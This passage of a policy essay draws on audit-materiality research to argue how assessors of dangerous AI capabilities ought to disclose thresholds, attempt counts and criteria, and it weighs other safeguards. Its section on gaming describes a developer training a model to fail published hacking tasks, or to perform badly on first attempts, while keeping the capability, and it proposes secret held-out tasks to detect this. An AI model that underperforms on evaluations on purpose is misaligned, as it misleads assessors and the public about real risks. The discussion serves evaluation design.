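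In *The effect of audit materiality disclosures on investors' decision making*, Christensen, Eilifsen and colleagues (2020) tested whether investors use that number. They recruited 246 professional investors in the United States and Britain, most with between 6 and 25 years of experience. Each played the manager of a fund that owned 3% of a fictional toolmaker's shares or debt, and could change the holding to between 1% and 5%. Some saw an audit report with a threshold of 4% of pre-tax profit, some saw 10%, and a control group saw no threshold.

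Disclosing a threshold made no detectable difference overall, but the level had a small effect. Investors who saw a 10% threshold chose an average holding of 3.50%, compared with 3.28% for those who saw a 4% threshold, even though a 10% threshold usually means that the auditor did less work and could have missed larger errors. Two follow-up experiments with 91 British investors did not support the explanation that investors took the 4% threshold as a sign that the auditor thought the company was risky. Fewer than 10% of these investors correctly explained how the threshold relates to the auditor's effort and the risk of error.

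The investors did not know what the threshold meant, even though the researchers had excluded anyone who could not remember the number they had seen.

Readers of an AI assessment would probably understand a 20% threshold more easily, because a model that scores above it fails. The number of attempts is much more like audit materiality. If one report gives a score of 18% from a single attempt at each task and another gives 40% from ten attempts, a reader might think the first model is safer when its assessor only tested it less thoroughly. That mistake would reward weak testing, just as the investors slightly favoured the looser audit. Assessors should therefore state in words that fewer attempts make a test easier to pass.

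The thresholds are also hard to compare. Dwyer, Brennan and Kirwan (2022), in *Auditor Materiality in Expanded Audit Reports*, read the audit reports of 328 large British companies for 2015. Auditors had calculated their thresholds from ten kinds of figure, including profit, assets and revenue. Those who used a measure of profit set the threshold at 2% to 8.6% of it. In 160 reports, the auditor first adjusted the profit, for example by leaving out the cost of a reorganisation, and in 128 of these the adjustment raised the threshold.

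Adjusting profit can greatly change the threshold above which an error counts as important. Rolls-Royce's auditor excluded gains and losses on currency and other contracts, arguing that they made profit too volatile, and set the threshold at £66 million. The same percentage of unadjusted profit would have given £7.2 million. The auditor may have had a good reason, but an error of £30 million would count as important only under the lower threshold.

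Most auditors who left items out did not state how much they had removed, so readers could not easily redo the calculation. Dwyer and colleagues recommend publishing the adjusted and unadjusted figures together. This is the accounting equivalent of reporting whether another defensible choice would change the verdict, and some evidence suggests it would help. Eilifsen, Hamilton and Messier (2020) found that a published threshold helped investors judge an uncertain estimate when they could also see how much the estimate might change. Investors needed both numbers to see when an estimate could change by several times the threshold, which gave them a reason to worry.

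The evidence from real markets is mixed. Compliance Week reported a study that found that, after Britain expanded auditors' reports, there were fewer unusual accounting adjustments and fewer companies that only just met analysts' forecasts. Audits did not become significantly slower or more expensive. The article suggests that auditors may have gained leverage over their clients, which fits the idea that disclosure mainly affects those who disclose. But Britain also expanded the reports of companies' audit committees, so the changes cannot be attributed to the auditors' disclosures alone. Minutti-Meza's *The art of conversation* reviews the wider research and concludes that data from real reports do not consistently show better audits or new information for investors.

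One reason may be that auditors can comply without revealing much. They gain little directly from being frank, and they risk a quarrel with the client or a lawsuit from shareholders. In its report on the construction company Carillion for 2016, KPMG listed contract revenue and the value of past acquisitions among the main audit risks. Carillion revealed severe problems in 2017 and collapsed in 2018, and the alleged irregularities were in those areas. KPMG had not told readers how doubtful the figures were, and Minutti-Meza thinks the wording of its report was unlikely to have made investors look more closely.

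Reports can also become repetitive over time. In *Extended auditor's reports* (2016), the FRC reviewed 278 reports from the second year of extended reporting and praised more detailed descriptions of risk. It later acknowledged concerns that reports had become too long and contained too much standard wording. AI assessors' reports could develop the same problems if a law only gives assessors a list of headings to fill in. Requiring numbers, and a verdict under at least one stricter choice, would make it harder to reuse last year's text.

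### When few readers can judge the criteria

If professional investors misread a threshold that auditors have published for years, most hospital managers and voters will not understand elicitation budgets any better. This is a serious objection to relying on the public to catch bad criteria, but a weaker one to relying on a few experts. Two researchers read every platform audit in the study by Solarova and colleagues, and anyone who finds the audits too technical can now read the researchers' criticisms instead.

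Expert readers need time and money, however. Dwyer and colleagues had to collect the audit thresholds by hand because the usual financial databases did not contain them. AI assessments also have no equivalent of a share price, which can reflect the views of a few well-informed investors even if everyone else ignores the report. A regulator that requires disclosure should therefore budget for expert readers.

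Some judgements may be impossible to write down fully. Dwyer and colleagues borrow a comparison from the organisational theorist Haridimos Tsoukas, who imagined a camera in an operating theatre that records what the surgeon does but misses the skill and experience behind each decision. An assessor who decides that a model's written reasoning looks suspicious may also be unable to explain that decision fully. The assessor can publish examples and the views of colleagues who disagreed, but readers will still have to take part of the judgement on trust, much more than they would with a count of solved tasks.

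### Gaming and hazardous information

Publishing a test for dangerous abilities can help a developer beat it. The developer wants a low score, so it could train the model to fail the published tasks while leaving its hacking ability intact. If a model would otherwise solve 23 of the firm's 100 networks, the developer needs to train it to fail only four of those 23 to get it under the threshold.

The firm can avoid most of this by publishing its rules and keeping most of its tasks private. Suppose it releases 20 randomly chosen networks as examples and keeps the other 80 secret. A model that solves about 23% of the secret networks would have only about a 0.5% chance (0.77²⁰) of failing all 20 examples by luck. If it did fail them all, the firm would have good reason to suspect that the developer had trained it to fail them. Once the firm had replaced the secret tasks, it could publish them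 so that other researchers could check their quality.

Developers can still game the test in some ways when the tasks are private. A developer that knows the firm allows one attempt can build a product that hacks badly on the first try and well on the third. It can also stop improving its safeguards once the model scores 19%. But secret rules would be worse, because honest developers could not prepare for them and nobody could contest them. The firm could publish a range, such as one to fifty attempts, and choose the exact number after the developer hands over the model.

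Some details would be dangerous to publish. A hacking task might contain a flaw that exists in real software, and a biology test might reveal which step of making a weapon experts find hardest. Redacting such details is reasonable, but public safety rarely justifies hiding the threshold, the number of attempts or the passing rule. A regulator could require assessors to always publish the rules and scores, and to share the hazardous contents only with officials or a second assessor who can keep them secure.

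### An open choice can still be wrong

The invented firm could publish everything in the list and still have chosen a bad threshold. Disclosure might even spread the mistake, since rivals can copy a published 20% more easily than a secret one. The experiment with suggested answers gives little reason to expect a label to stop them. An expiry date might work better, because a firm that copied the figure would have to find a new justification when the date passed.

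Disclosure also cannot give the firm the right to make a value choice. *Asymmetric Investor Materiality and the Effects of Disclosure* reports an experiment in which non-professional investors who had seen no auditor's threshold set lower thresholds for an important error than auditors typically do, and lower ones for bad news than for good. People who might lose their files to ransomware could likewise prefer 5% to the firm's 20%. Publishing the 20% figure would tell them about the disagreement but give them no way to change the figure.

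### What other safeguards would add

Legislators could combine disclosure with several other controls. Each one deals with a different failure.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Public comment | People at risk had no say, or the assessor missed an objection | Delay, and unpaid work for those who comment |
| Regulator approval | The assessor had no authority to make a value choice | Expert officials; a bad approval affects every developer |
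| Public register of interpretations | Assessors use conflicting readings that nobody has compared | Upkeep; common readings may start to look official |
| Second assessor | The first assessor made an error or favoured its client | Up to the price of another assessment |
| Route of appeal | A bad reading stays in force after someone has found the fault | Delay, and an expert body to hear cases |

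Public comment can catch problems early if somebody acts on it. Before Britain expanded its audit reports, the FRC received 31 responses to its final consultation, and 52% of them warned about standard wording. The FRC expanded the reports anyway, and years later it was recording the same complaint. An assessor that invites comments should have to publish a reply to each serious objection, even if it doesn't change the criteria.

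Public consultation is also slow. According to Minutti-Meza, the British, American and international bodies had received 1,037 letters about expanded audit reports by 2020. Even the FRC, which moved fastest, took 29 months to get from its first discussion paper to its final rule. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they would double eight times in that period. A 30-day comment period on one threshold would be more practical. The assessor would have to contact hospitals and small businesses directly, since few will be checking its website.

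**Regulator approval** is the only one of these safeguards that puts public authority behind a threshold before anyone relies on it. New York's DIGIT could provide something close to it by regulation, while Illinois would need a new law. Officials could decide which harms to test for, where to set the threshold and which errors to risk, and leave the choice of software tools to the assessor. The approval should expire after perhaps six or twelve months so that the criteria keep up with new models.

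An official who lacks the skill to question the 20% figure might approve it anyway, and a developer could then cite the approval in court. If the regulator has no qualified staff, a judgement that is openly the private assessor's own is safer than an unconsidered official endorsement.

**A public register of interpretations** would be the cheapest to run. California's register will list auditors and their procedures, while this one would list how assessors read the law. Each entry would give the legal phrase, the assessor's reading, the source and reasons for that reading, the threshold, and the date when the assessor must review it. A researcher could then compare every reading of "substantially complied" in an afternoon, instead of searching through reports on developers' websites.

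The register should also list objections and later rulings beside each entry. Otherwise, a judge might see that eight of ten assessors use 20% and treat that figure as the industry's consensus, when seven of them had copied it from the eighth. Requiring each firm to name the source of its figure would reveal the copying.

A second assessor could test whether the first one's choices decided the verdict, but readers may not know what to do with two opinions. Cain and colleagues found that people gave less weight to biased advice when they also had unbiased advice, though only under narrow conditions. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, the disclosures had to identify which adviser had a conflict, the bias had to be obvious, and both pieces of advice had to arrive together. A regulator could meet most of these conditions by publishing the two reports on the same day, with a statement of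 who chose and paid each assessor. But the regulator cannot make a subtle bias obvious, so the assessors should also have to explain which choices caused them to disagree.

A second assessment would cost at least $300,000, and over $1 million if it had to cover the whole company, by Brundage and colleagues' estimates. A regulator could save money by ordering one only for close calls, where the first assessor's disclosure shows that another defensible choice would reverse the verdict. An assessor might then hide close calls to avoid scrutiny, so the regulator should also order second assessments of a few comfortable passes, chosen at random.

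A route of appeal matters most when a fault in the published criteria is obvious but nobody is required to fix it. Who may appeal is as important as who hears the appeal. If only developers can appeal, they will challenge strict interpretations and leave lenient ones alone, so the criteria will become more lenient over time. Legislators could let hospitals, customers and others who might be harmed by a lenient audit ask an expert panel to review a published interpretation, without giving them a right to damages.

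They would also have to decide whether a developer may release its model while the panel deliberates. Making the developer wait could let a competitor file a weak appeal just to cause delay, but if the developer can go ahead, the panel might rule after the harm has happened. A sensible compromise is to hold the release only when a second assessor has also failed the model, and to give the panel a few weeks to decide.
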